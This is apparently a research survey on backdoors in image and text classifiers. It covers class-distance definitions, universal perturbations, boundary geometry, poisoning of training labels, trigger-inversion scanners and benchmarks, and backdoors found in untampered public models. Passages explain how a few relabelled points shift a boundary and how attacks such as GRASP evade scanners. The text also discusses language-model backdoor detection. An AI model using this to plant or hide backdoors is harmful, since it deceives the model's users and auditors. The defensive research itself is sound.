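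A single shift that moves a given fraction of a class across the boundary must be at least as long as the margin that covers the same fraction, because each image that crosses must travel at least its own margin. The shift can be much longer than that margin, and the gap tends to widen with the number of dimensions, because the direction to the nearest boundary can differ more from image to image. For two-pixel images, that direction can vary only around a circle, but for images with 150,528 numbers it can vary in far more ways.

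A large class distance therefore does not protect individual images. In the first example, 0.6 percent of class a lies within 0.5 of the boundary, although the class distance is 4.28. Tao and colleagues say that enlarging class distances does not defend against adversarial examples, and they treat the two measures as complementary.

### Is the size of a static backdoor constant?

The average in the definition makes no difference for a fixed added vector, but it can for a patch, depending on the norm. Suppose a patch turns one pixel white, and that pixel has the values 0, 0.5 and 0.9 in three images. The changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.1, so the average is 0.53 in both L1 and L2. In L0, the change is 1 for all three images, but it would be 0 for an image where the pixel was already white.

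Even adding the same vector to every image can change some images less than others. If a pixel is at 0.95 and the vector adds 0.1, the result is clipped to the maximum of 1, so the pixel changes by only 0.05.

In their experiments, Tao and colleagues report the mask's norm, which differs slightly from the quantity they define. On a scale from 0 to 1, a patch changes a pixel value by m·|d − x|, which is never more than m. If the mask is counted once for each colour channel, its norm is therefore at least as large as the L1 size of the change. One advantage of using the mask's norm is that a white patch does not count as smaller just because the test photographs are pale.

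### How to measure the distance in a real network

Nobody can list all the backdoors of a real network, so Tao and colleagues estimate the class distance by trigger inversion, an optimization that searches for a small mask and pattern with the required effect. They take 100 random validation images of class a and run the search for 1,000 epochs, looking for a patch that moves 90 of the images to class b. The search starts from random values, so they run it three times and keep the smallest successful patch.

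The result is an upper bound on the size of the smallest patch that works on those 100 images. A smaller patch may exist, since the search can get stuck before finding it, and transformations other than patches might be smaller still. The result isn't an upper bound for the whole class, because the patch may work less often on new images.

Tao and colleagues tested how much the measured distance depends on the choice of images. For a normally trained CIFAR-10 network, they repeated the measurement with 100 different sets of 100 images. The average distance over all 90 ordered pairs of classes was 57.48, with a standard deviation of 4.56. With 200 images per set, the average rose to 61.31. For a network trained on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the same change raised the average from 69.25 to 73.43. A patch that must work on more images probably depends less on the peculiarities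 of a few. Both increases are small, but they suggest that using 100 images slightly underestimates the distance for the whole class.

The small standard deviation shows that the method is repeatable, but not that it is accurate. A search that always stopped at twice the true minimum would be just as repeatable. For one CIFAR-10 network, the usual method gave an average distance of 60.67, while a different search method, ABS, gave 166.12. ABS either replaces a pixel completely or leaves it alone, so it cannot make the change smaller by blending. The two methods ranked four versions of that network in the same order. Class distances are therefore useful for comparing models measured in the same way, but the absolute numbers depend on the search.

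Here are some of the average distances for the CIFAR-10 network:

| Pair | Distance | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|
| Plane to car | 45 | 67 |
| Cat to dog | 32 | 38 |
| Ship to plane | 33 | 41 |
| Car to deer | 92 | 61 |

The standard deviations for single pairs were between 2 and 7, so the difference between the plane-to-car and car-to-plane distances is not just sampling noise. Planes were easy to turn into other classes, with an average distance of 45 to the other nine, compared with 78 for cars. Cat to dog was the smallest of the 90 distances and car to deer the largest, as most people would guess from the pictures.

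Distances in a normally trained ImageNet network were less intuitive. The patch that turned turtles into birds had a size of 615, while the one that turned dogs into cats had a size of 1,058, even though a dog looks more like a cat to a person than a turtle looks like a bird. These sizes add up all three colour channels, so the turtle patch covers about 205 pixels, roughly a 14 by 14 square, or 0.4 percent of a 224 by 224 image. It changed the label of more than 90 percent of the turtles. Tao and colleagues suggest that the network has overfitted to simple features of the target class, such as a small pattern of colours, and that the patch supplies these features. The class distance depends on the smallest change that makes the model predict the target class, which may have little to do with how similar the classes look. These are just a few pairs in one network, so we can't tell from them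 how often the order goes against intuition.

### Why one change can move many images

It is surprising that such small shared changes exist in networks nobody has tampered with. If the nearest boundary lay in an unrelated direction for each image, a shared shift would have to be enormous. Most of the research on this concerns universal adversarial perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define one as a vector v that satisfies two conditions:

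- ‖v‖p ≤ ξ
- P(M(x + v) ≠ M(x)) ≥ 1 − δ, where x is a random natural image.

The vector v must be short, and adding it must change the label of nearly every image, though the new label can be any other class. To find v, the algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current v does not change an image's label, the algorithm adds to v the shortest extra change that takes the image across the decision boundary, then cuts v back to the permitted size. It repeats this until v works on enough images.

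For each of six ImageNet networks, adding a single vector changed the labels of 77.8 to 93.7 percent of new images, with no pixel value changing by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The search for these vectors used 10,000 images. For one of the networks, a vector found with only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed the labels of over 30 percent of new images.

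In one of the networks, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed about 85 percent of labels, while a random vector with the same norm changed only 10 percent. (An average image has a norm of about 50,000.) Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues calculate that a random vector would need a norm of about 20,000 to change the label of a typical image, and that a universal perturbation would need to be about that large if the boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations. Since a norm of 2,000 is enough to change most labels, the orientations must be related.

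For each image x, they computed r(x), the shortest change that takes the image across the boundary. This vector meets the boundary at a right angle, so it shows the boundary's orientation near x. For many images, these vectors lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the full image space. A random vector of norm 2,000 from a 100-dimensional subspace of this kind changed 38 percent of labels, nearly four times as many as an ordinary random vector. That is less than half as many as the perturbation from the search changed, so the common orientation explains only part of the effect.

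#### Flat boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, turned this explanation into a theorem. They choose units in which every image is at distance 1 from the boundary, and assume that the boundary is locally flat. They also assume that the vectors r(x) lie almost entirely in a subspace of m dimensions, with at least a fraction 1 − ξ of each vector's length inside it. (This ξ is unrelated to the size limit above.) Then there is a vector v of length at most

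√(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ)), with e ≈ 2.718,

such that for at least a share 1 − δ of images, adding v or subtracting v changes the label. The proof picks v at random from the subspace. A random vector in m dimensions has a component of about 1/√m of its length in any given direction, so v must be about √m times as long as the distance it has to cover.

For a linear classifier with ten classes, every boundary is perpendicular to the difference between two of the ten weight vectors, so m is 9. With δ = 0.1 and ξ = 0, the bound is 49.5. This is still loose, but using the full 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images instead of the common subspace would raise it to 914.

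The theorem allows both v and −v because one vector cannot move points on both sides of a flat boundary across it. If v moves class a into class b, it moves class b farther from a. A backdoor from a to b needs to move only class a, so this limitation doesn't affect it. With one flat boundary, all images of class a share the same shortest direction across it, as in the line example.

In deep networks, however, the vectors r(x) span more dimensions than there are classes, so the bound is too large to explain the tiny perturbations that the search finds. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that the flat model is incomplete.

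#### Curved boundaries

In their second model, the boundary can curve around the image. Suppose the region that the classifier labels *a* is a disc of radius 5, and an image lies 4 from the centre, so the shortest way out is 1 unit long. If we instead move the image sideways, at a right angle to the shortest way, it leaves the disc after 3 units in either direction, since 3² + 4² = 5². With a flat boundary, it would never get out by moving sideways.

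So if the boundary curves inward in the same sideways direction for many images, a vector in that direction can move them all, even if their shortest ways out have nothing in common. In the theorem for this model, κ measures the curvature in a subspace of m dimensions, and a share 1 − β of the directions in the subspace must have at least this curvature for almost every image. Then some vector of length at most

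√(2·ln(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. The disc corresponds to κ = 0.1. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.6, compared with 165 for a flat boundary whose normals fill 100 dimensions. In the flat model, extra dimensions make the bound worse, and in the curved model they make it better, because a random direction in a large subspace is more reliably sideways for every image.

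The experiments fit this account. For a small CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 100 training images to find the directions in which the boundary curved inward most on average. They then drew random vectors from the subspace of these directions, each a fifth as long as random noise would have to be to change the network's labels for most images. These vectors changed the labels of nearly 85 percent of new images, about as many as the perturbations from the 2016 search, which needs at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest directions changed far fewer labels.

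Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, correct errors in earlier curvature estimates and find that the boundary curves inward in some directions and outward in others at every point they examined. Inward curvature is therefore not a general property of these boundaries. Mean curvature tends to be more outward (more negative) in normally trained networks than in networks trained on adversarial examples. These results do not refute the theorem, which requires inward curvature only in a small shared subspace. Paiton and colleagues searched for nearby boundaries around each image separately, so they did not test whether different images share the curved directions. They also found that the boundary stays close to an image throughout subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, with the distance growing slowly as dimensions are added. If each image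 has that many short paths across the boundary, a single direction seems more likely to move many images across it.

#### The change as evidence for a class

Another explanation refers to features instead of geometry. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes perturbations that push every image towards the class "sea lion". When these are enlarged, a person can recognise sea lion shapes in them. The network's answer depends mainly on the perturbation, and the photograph underneath acts like noise. An adversarial perturbation made for a single image doesn't dominate in this way.

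The two explanations are compatible. In a linear classifier, the direction perpendicular to the boundary between a and b is the weights for b minus the weights for a. Moving any image in this direction is the same as adding evidence for b and removing evidence for a.

### From universal perturbations to class pairs

*CEPA* (2024), a paper on backdoor detection, describes universal perturbations as 'a kind of "natural" or "intrinsic" backdoor'. Under the definition of Tao and colleagues, that is only partly right, because a backdoor needs a target class and most universal perturbations have none. The difference is smaller in practice than this suggests. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the images of most classes ended up with one of a few dominant labels, although their search did not target any particular label.

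In *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) searched normally trained networks for the exact counterpart of a label-specific backdoor, a single vector that moves a chosen source class to a chosen target without moving other classes. The vector could change no pixel value by more than 15 out of 255. In two ImageNet networks, the vectors moved an average of about 73 percent of the source class over ten pairs of classes. The best pair was photocopier to castle, for which they moved 94 percent of the source class in one network and 86 percent in the other. However, 14 to 17 percent of images from other classes also moved to the target.

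When Benz and colleagues left out the requirement to leave other classes unaffected, the vectors also moved many images from those classes to the target. A vector that adds evidence for castles to a photocopier image will probably add it to a flagpole image too. The smallest backdoor from one class may therefore be close to a universal one, and limiting it to that class takes extra work.

Tao and colleagues say that targeted universal perturbations are very hard to find under an L-infinity limit. Benz and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic, although their 73 percent is well short of the 90 percent that counts as success when measuring class distance. A patch has no limit on how much it may change a single pixel, so it can reach 90 percent by changing a few pixels a lot.

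### How poisoned examples move the boundary

A class distance can also shrink because someone has altered the training data. Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, analyse how much the boundary moves when a few training examples near it get the wrong label. They work with features, the activations in the network's second-to-last layer, and represent each class by its average feature vector μ. Between classes 1 and 2 they define a thin band of feature vectors z:

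|⟨z − (μ1 + μ2)/2, μ1 − μ2⟩| ≤ ε

The angle brackets denote the inner product, so the band contains the points close to the plane halfway between the two averages. Few training examples lie there, so a wrongly labelled point in the band has few correctly labelled neighbours to counteract it, and moving the boundary across the band affects few clean images. Feng and colleagues report that a relabelled point in the band changed the network's parameters about ten times as much as one from the interior of a class. With five to ten relabelled points, the probability that points in the band got the new label rose above 95 percent.

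They also prove that the share of the band that keeps its old label falls exponentially with the number k of relabelled points, while the loss of accuracy on clean inputs grows at most in proportion to k/N, where N is the size of the training set. The proof makes strong assumptions: the final layer is linear, the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), and each relabelled point influences the parameters independently of the others. Deep networks do not have a strongly convex loss. The proof also assumes that each point moves the boundary in the right direction on average, and that the boundary already runs through the band. In the line example, the band would be centred on −1, halfway between the class means, while the boundary is at 0.

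The exponential result describes how reliably a band gets the new label, provided the band is thin enough, and not how far the boundary moves. Under the same assumptions, the total change in the parameters is at most proportional to k/N, so a few points in a large training set can move the boundary only a little.

In the line example, the boundary can move slightly without adding many errors, but it can't move far. If it moves from 0 to −0.2, the model mislabels only another 0.12 percent of class a, and the shift needed to move 90 percent of the class across the boundary falls from 4.28 to 4.08. Reducing that shift to 2.28 would require moving the boundary to −2. The model would then mislabel 16 percent of class a, which is too many errors for a strong backdoor to stay hidden.

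A trigger gets around this by using a direction in which clean images do not vary. Suppose each input has a second number t, like a corner pixel that is always black, so that t = 0 for all clean inputs. Before poisoning, the model outputs b when x is above 0. After poisoning, it outputs b when x + 10t is above 0. Its outputs on clean inputs do not change, but raising t by 0.43 now moves 90 percent of class a to b. Using t to move b to a would require lowering it below 0, which is impossible for a black pixel, so the distance from b to a is still 1.64.

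The repair method in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) relies on a similar effect inside the network. According to the paper, backdoor training tends to pull the target class's boundary closer to the clean classes, so an unusually small change in activations is enough to reach the target class.

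## Searching for the transformation

A model has a backdoor under this definition if a suitable transformation T exists. Researchers search for T by minimizing a single quantity that combines its success and its size.

The condition M(T(x)) = b is either true or false, so if a slightly altered patch still fails, the label doesn't show whether the patch got better or worse. The model's score for class b, p_b, changes gradually, so searches instead minimize the cross-entropy loss −ln p_b(T(x)) plus a penalty on the size of T, which replaces the requirement that T be small. The weights of M stay fixed while gradient descent adjusts T. Each step calculates how the total would respond to a tiny change in each of T's coefficients, then moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers the total.

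### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (2019) is the model for most later searches. Wang and colleagues use the mask-and-pattern form T(x) = (1 − m)x + m·d. For a candidate target b, they choose m and d to minimize

average of −ln p_b(T(x)) + λ·‖m‖1

where the average runs over clean images. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels needs 50,176 mask values, shared by the three colour channels, and 150,528 pattern values. The mask can take any value between 0 and 1, because gradient descent needs quantities that it can change gradually.

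The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a patch's size. Suppose one patch has size 30 and an average loss of 0.01, and another has size 20 and an average loss of 0.5. With λ = 0.01 the totals are 0.31 and 0.70, so the search selects the larger patch. With λ = 0.1 they are 3.01 and 2.50, so it selects the smaller, less reliable patch. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search to keep the success rate above 99 percent.

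They run the search once for each class, using images from all the other classes, and get one trigger size per class. If someone has planted a backdoor, they expect its target to have an unusually small one. Their illustration has three classes along a line, where moving every input into class A takes a long shift. Training on triggered images adds a new dimension, and a short step along it leads into A from anywhere on the line. This is the same shortcut as the always-black corner pixel in the x + 10t example. If δ(b) is the smallest size that moves all other classes to b, the reasoning is

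δ(b) ≤ size of the attacker's trigger ≪ δ(c) for every other class c.

The first inequality holds if the attacker's trigger is reliable enough, because that trigger is one of the candidates. The second is an assumption about typical models and attackers. It fails if the attacker uses a large trigger or if some other class is easy to reach without a backdoor.

To decide what counts as unusually small, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation. Suppose the search gives these sizes for ten classes:

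12, 48, 52, 55, 57, 60, 63, 66, 70, 75

The median is 58.5. The distances from it range from 1.5 to 46.5, and their median is 7. Multiplying 7 by 1.4826 gives 10.4, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number, so the first class has an index of 46.5/10.4 = 4.5. The rule flags any class below the median with an index above 2. If the smallest size were 40 instead of 12, its index would be 1.8 and the model would pass.

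Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They poisoned four themselves, using white squares as triggers, and other researchers made the remaining two with triggers designed to excite particular neurons. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six backdoored models and below 2 for all the matching clean ones. In four of the six, the rule flagged only the true target. In a network that recognises 1,283 faces, it also flagged 23 other labels. In a normal distribution, about 2.3 percent of values lie far enough below the median to be flagged, which would be 29 of the 1,282 untouched labels. The estimate is rough, since no label in the clean version of that network reached an index of 2.

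Wang and colleagues count the 23 labels as false positives but note that these labels are more vulnerable than the rest. The labels might not be errors under the 2024 definition by Tao and colleagues, which counts a small trigger that moves nearly all images to a label as a backdoor, whoever caused it.

The comparison between classes can fail even when the search works. On a network that classifies 43 kinds of traffic sign, when the backdoor trigger was a white square larger than 14 by 14 pixels (19 percent of the image), the search recovered a trigger similar in size to those for clean labels. When more than eight labels had backdoors, small triggers were no longer unusual. The search still recovered a correct trigger for every infected label.

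### The cost of looking for a victim class

A trigger that moves only one class is harder to find. In a ten-class model with equally common classes, it works on about 11 percent of the images from the nine non-target classes, so a search that requires 99 percent success across those images will reject it. Wang and colleagues therefore propose searching separately for each ordered pair of victim and target, using only the victim class's images. In a test on MNIST, they detected a backdoor planted between one pair of digits.

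With n classes, searching every ordered pair of victim and target takes n(n − 1) searches, compared with n when searching once per target. MNIST needs 90 searches instead of 10, and the traffic signs need 1,806 instead of 43. For the face network, each search took 14.6 seconds on a single graphics processor, so scanning all 1,283 targets took 5.2 hours. At the same speed, its 1,644,806 ordered pairs would take 278 days. Wang and colleagues suggest that a divide-and-conquer method could replace the extra factor of n with log n, but they did not develop it.

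Most attempts to save time stop unpromising searches early. In the face network, the ranking of labels by trigger size was mostly stable after about ten rounds of optimization. Completing the search for only the 100 top-ranked labels and 100 random ones reduced the time to 1.3 hours. Stopping early can miss the true target if its trigger is still large at that point. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model whose target label had a larger trigger than many other labels until the fifth round. The K-Arm scanner still found the target because it chooses which label to work on partly at random and also considers how fast each trigger is shrinking. K-Arm took 62 to 99 percent less time than two older scanners that work through every label.

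### Which transformations can a search find?

Gradient descent adjusts numbers, so a search must start with a formula for T with free coefficients, and it can find only transformations of that form. The formula in *Neural Cleanse* suits patches. It can blend a picture with a fixed pattern, but it can't increase the contrast or bend a straight line, and the penalty on the mask steers the search away from changes to the whole picture.

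In their 2024 framework, Tao and colleagues use two broader formulas. The first keeps the mask and pattern but computes both from the image:

T(x) = (1 − m(x))·x + m(x)·d(x)

The functions m and d are the same for all images, but their outputs vary with the image, so this formula covers dynamic backdoors. A constant mask and pattern are a special case.

The other formula is for changes of style and texture:

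T(x) = Decoder(conv(Encoder(x)))

The encoder is a ready-made network that turns the image into a grid of abstract features, and the decoder turns such a grid back into an image. A single convolution between them replaces each feature with a weighted sum of the features at and around its position, using the same weights at every position. The search adjusts only these weights. Tao and colleagues found that one convolution was enough for the backdoors they studied.

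For either formula, they minimize the average over images of the victim class of

−ln p_b(T(x)) + α·k·(Φ(h(T(x)), h(x))/β)^q

where h, Φ and β are the description, distance and threshold from their pragmatic definition, α and k are weights, and q is greater than 1. With q = 10, the power is 0.001 when the change is half the permitted size, 1 at the limit, and 58 at one and a half times the limit. Small changes are therefore almost free, while changes beyond the limit quickly become very costly. *Neural Cleanse* penalizes every bit of size and looks for the smallest trigger. The 2024 search looks for any trigger within the limit, which is enough to establish a backdoor but not to measure a class distance.

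To choose h and Φ, Tao and colleagues sorted known attacks on image classifiers by the space in which the change is small (the regulation space) and the norm that measures it:

| Class | Regulation space | Norm | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Pixels | L0 | Fixed patches, input-dependent patches, composites of two pictures |
| II | Pixels | L2 | Slight warping (WaNet), "invisible" triggers |
| III | Pixels | L-infinity | Faint blended patterns, reflections, wave-shaped stripes (SIG) |
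| IV | Features | L2 | Colour filters, style changes made by a generative network (DFST) |

An attack's class depends on where its size is measured, which may differ from where the attacker makes the change. The "invisible" attack alters an image's internal representation in another network, but it is in Class II because the resulting image differs little from the original in pixel L2 distance. No attack in the collection limits the number of changed features, perhaps because it is hard to change an image in a way that affects only a few of them.

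A more flexible formula also brings T closer to an adversarial attack on each image, which the definition fails to exclude. If m(x) and d(x) were flexible enough, they could imitate such an attack or memorize the images used in the search. For input-dependent triggers, Tao and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 300 and 100 for the other types.

#### The same change inside the network

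Another way to keep T uniform is to require the same effect on the model's internal activations, even if the pixels change differently in each image. In 2022 a different group, Wang, Mei and colleagues, introduced a search based on this idea, called FeatureRE, in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*. They split M into a part A that computes features from the image and a part B that computes the label from the features. A backdoor has to work whatever else is in the picture, so they expect the trigger to set certain features to nearly fixed values and let the others vary.

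Suppose there are three features and the trigger always sets the third to 5. The triggered images then lie on a plane and differ only in the other two features. Wang, Mei and colleagues call this set a hyperplane, though it has fewer dimensions than a true hyperplane if the trigger fixes more than one feature. They examined six kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 networks, including colour filters and warping, and found that most triggered images had similar values on the relevant neurons.

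FeatureRE searches for an image transformation F, itself a neural network, and a feature mask m at the same time. It minimizes the loss for class b after replacing the masked features of clean images with their average values on transformed images. There are three limits:

- F(x) must stay close to x.
- The masked features must vary little from one transformed image to another.
- The mask must be small.

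The published algorithm checks every pair of source and target classes and reports a backdoor if the success rate exceeds 80 percent. It therefore doesn't need a comparison between classes.

#### A change of space

The same group generalized the patch formula the following year. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, define a trigger by

T(x) = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·t)

Here φ converts the image into another representation, the mask m and pattern t modify that representation, and φ⁻¹ converts the result back into an image. If φ leaves the image unchanged, the whole transformation is the ordinary patch.

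For a two-pixel image, φ could return the average of the two pixels and half their difference. The image (0.2, 0.6) becomes (0.4, 0.2). A "patch" that sets the first number to 0.7 gives (0.7, 0.2), which converts back to (0.5, 0.9). The same patch turns the image (0.5, 0.7) into (0.6, 0.8). The patch replaces one number in the new representation but changes both pixels, by 0.3 in the first image and 0.1 in the second.

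UNICORN also searches for φ, using one neural network for φ and another for its inverse. Such networks can express so many transformations that the formula alone excludes very little, so the search relies mostly on added constraints. Applying φ and then its inverse must return almost the same image, the mask may cover at most 10 percent of the new representation, and the resulting image must score at least 0.85 on a standard measure of visual similarity. The last constraint, again on the model's activations, is that the model must still output b when up to 10 percent of the activations come from a triggered image and the rest from an unrelated clean image.

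In tests on one network, removing this last constraint reduced the average success rate on new images from 94 to 65 percent. Removing a constraint cannot make the best solution to the search problem worse, so the search must have either stopped at a poor solution or found triggers that did not generalize beyond the ten images per class it used.

UNICORN's triggers worked on an average of 95.6 percent of new images across eight kinds of attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. On one CIFAR-10 network, the *Neural Cleanse* search reached 92 percent for a patch backdoor but only 62 percent for warping and 56 percent for an attack that reduces the number of colour levels. UNICORN exceeded 99 percent on all three. These figures measure how well the search recovers a working trigger from a model known to be backdoored, not how often it would wrongly flag a clean model.

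### Starting from a single image

All these searches enforce uniformity by optimizing one T on many images at once. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) instead optimizes T on one image and tests for uniformity afterwards.

Minimizing the loss for one image would normally produce an adversarial example, whose faint noise has no effect on other images. To prevent this, Sun and Kolter's method, SmoothInv, averages the model's scores over 40 copies of the image, each with different random noise added. A faint adversarial change is lost in the noise, but a strong feature such as the backdoor's patch still affects the average. SmoothInv then searches for a perturbation p with L2 norm at most ε that raises the averaged score for class b.

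Every class gets the same limit ε, so the sizes of the perturbations cannot identify the target. Sun and Kolter add each perturbation p to other clean images and measure how often it succeeds. For the true target, p worked on most of these images, with a success rate close to 100 percent on backdoored ImageNet classifiers. For the other classes, p hardly transferred. In terms of the definition, the search finds a change r for one image x, and the transfer test checks whether the same r works for the rest of the class. Their experiments cover only patch backdoors, and the search must start from an image on which the backdoor works.

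### What does a found transformation prove?

A successful search proves that a transformation of a certain size moves images from the victim class to the target class with a certain success rate. Anyone with the model and some new images can check this without trusting the search. The search does not prove that an attacker used that transformation, or that there was an attacker, since searches also find small triggers in models trained normally on clean data.

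Even in a backdoored model, the found trigger can differ greatly from the planted one. Wang and colleagues compared the L1 norms of the masks in their six models:

| Model | Attacker's trigger | Found trigger |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| Faces, 1,283 people | 25 | 22.8 |
| Faces, 65 people | 576 | 171.1 |
| Faces, neuron-targeting square | 3,481 | 311.2 |
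| Faces, neuron-targeting watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four models, the search found a trigger that was in the same place as the original and looked roughly like it. In the last two, the trigger it found was somewhere else and looked different. This is partly because the network does not learn the exact trigger, so similar patterns also work, and the penalty on size then removes any pixels that aren't needed.

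A repair based on the found trigger can leave the attacker's original trigger working. In the model with the neuron-targeting square, Wang and colleagues disabled 30 percent of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the found trigger. The found trigger's success rate fell to 10.1 percent, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3 percent of images.

Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a method meant to identify where a trigger came from. Given a trigger from class a to class b, it finds the smallest set of neurons that separates the two classes: swapping their activations between images of a and b must swap the labels. It then does the same for images of a with and without the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably imitates an ordinary difference between the classes, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved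 the accuracy of several scanners, by 25 percent for *Neural Cleanse*. The definition does not distinguish triggers by origin, so the check concerns the model's history and not whether it has a backdoor.

### What does a failed search leave open?

A failed search shows only that one procedure found no suitable T in one family of functions, and that family may be too narrow. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), which tests searches on language models that classify text, one of the planted triggers was the token "mb". The older scanner PICCOLO could not have found it, because "mb" is not in the list of tokens that PICCOLO searches.

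The family may also contain a working trigger that gradient descent doesn't reach. This is likely when a trigger works only in its exact form, because a nearly correct patch then barely changes the scores and gives the search no direction to follow. Attackers can train for this by including near-copies of the trigger with correct labels. GRASP, an attack technique that Reese and colleagues describe, evades gradient-based searches by altering how the model responds to inputs near the trigger, without making the backdoor less effective. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, adds that inversion has serious difficulty with triggers made of several parts.

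Repeating the search from other starting points helps somewhat. One scanner, TopoTrigger, favors triggers that differ from the previous ones and penalizes those made of many separate pieces. But even many failed searches don't prove that a model is clean, and some cryptographic backdoors are designed so that no efficient search can find them.

### Scanners in 2025 and 2026

The early detection scores came from small tests. *Neural Cleanse* identified all six of its backdoored models, and FeatureRE had an average accuracy of 93 percent in 2022, with only 20 models in some of its tests. These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, re-tested both methods on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, alongside their own scanner, DFBScanner:

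| Scanner | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Time per CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Cleanse* | 58.3% | 13.8% | 383 seconds |
| FeatureRE | 43.7% | 12.9% | 381 seconds |
| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 0.95% | 0.001 seconds |

Yu and colleagues report an overall detection rate of 45.33 percent for *Neural Cleanse*, but their results for the four datasets add up to 700 of 1,200 models, or 58.3 percent. *Neural Cleanse* found every backdoor on MNIST, where all the triggers were patches, and 53 percent of those on CIFAR-10, which had ten kinds of attack.

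DFBScanner reads only the weights of the network's last layer instead of searching for a trigger. Training on triggered images tends to leave unusual values there for the target class, so DFBScanner compares statistics of these weights with those of clean models. Yu and colleagues first tuned it on another 864 backdoored and 160 clean models. On this benchmark, it is far faster and more accurate than the searches, but it detects traces of tampering and does not produce a T to test. It would miss a backdoored model with a small trigger and ordinary-looking weights.

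The results of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on detecting backdoors, favour searching for the transformation when models are larger. In the programme's final report, from January 2026, Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in its competitions. They found that weight analysis works best on small models with reference models for comparison, which is the setting Yu and colleagues tested. They found it much less effective on large, complex models. They also report that methods developed for one kind of model often fail on another and need substantial changes.

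The competitions mostly scored scanners by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For models that locate objects in pictures, the ODSCAN search reached 0.951 in one round and 0.926 in a harder one with more varied models. Older scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model, while the rules of the earlier round allowed 10 minutes. ODSCAN saves time by picking a few likely pairs of victim and target class before the main search. The triggers it recovers from backdoored models often work only 50 to 70 percent of the time, and patches can work more than 50 percent of the time on clean models, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in the target class.

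In language models that write text, the target can be any sentence instead of one of n labels. BAIT, the winning scanner for these models, searches for the target and ignores the trigger. It tries each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer to ordinary prompts, then checks whether the model continues with the same words almost regardless of the prompt. A model trained to produce one fixed sentence tends to complete it once it has the first word. BAIT scored a perfect 1.00 in the competition and averaged 0.98 in a test of 125 models, compared with 0.61 for searches that looked for trigger and target together. It works only if the attacker trained the model to produce a fixed target text. Reese and colleagues still describe large language models as an unsolved problem, since a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

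New searches for classifiers keep the basic form of *Neural Cleanse*. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) scans classifiers based on CLIP, a network that matches images with text. For each class, it looks for one perturbation that changes no pixel by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 and raises that class's score as far as possible above the highest score of any other class. *Neural Cleanse* instead fixes the success rate and minimizes the size of the perturbation. The images used in *CLIP-Inspector*'s search don't need labels or have to belong to any of the model's classes.

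In *CSO-LLM*, a method that searches directly over combinations of tokens performed best by a wide margin. Older methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" from some models but missed it in others, and they trailed especially far on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". Because results differ between models, any single score is hard to generalize. NIST, which ran the TrojAI leaderboard, warns that its scores apply only to the dataset on which a scanner was tested and do not measure the scanner's general quality.

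## Backdoors in models nobody tampered with

The definition applies regardless of where T came from, so a model trained normally on clean data can also have a backdoor. In a 2024 study, Tao and colleagues looked for these inherent backdoors in 54 models from reputable public sources and found 315, with at least one in every model.

### The search of 54 models

Forty of the models classify images. Of these, 20 are ImageNet models from the official website of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and 20 are CIFAR-10 models from two popular GitHub repositories. The other 14 models classify text. Tao and colleagues gave the total as 56 in a 2022 preprint, but the models they listed there also add up to 54.

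In each image model, they searched for universal backdoors to five or six random target classes and for label-specific backdoors between three to five random pairs of classes. They modelled the triggers on eleven known attacks. A trigger counted only if it was no larger than the injected trigger of the same type. Injected dynamic triggers cover 6 percent of the picture, for example, so an inherent one could cover up to 6 percent. This rule suits the question they were asking, which was whether an attacker gains anything by poisoning a model. It sets no minimum success rate, though, so the success rates are more informative than the total of 315. Here are the rates for universal backdoors in the 20 CIFAR-10 models:

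| Type | What the trigger does | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Covers a fixed spot | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% |
| Dynamic | Patch whose place and colours vary | 83.58% | 59.10–97.96% |
| Input-aware | Pattern computed from the image | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% |
| Composite | Mixes in half of another picture | 99.95% | 99.86–100% |
| WaNet | Warps the image slightly | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% |
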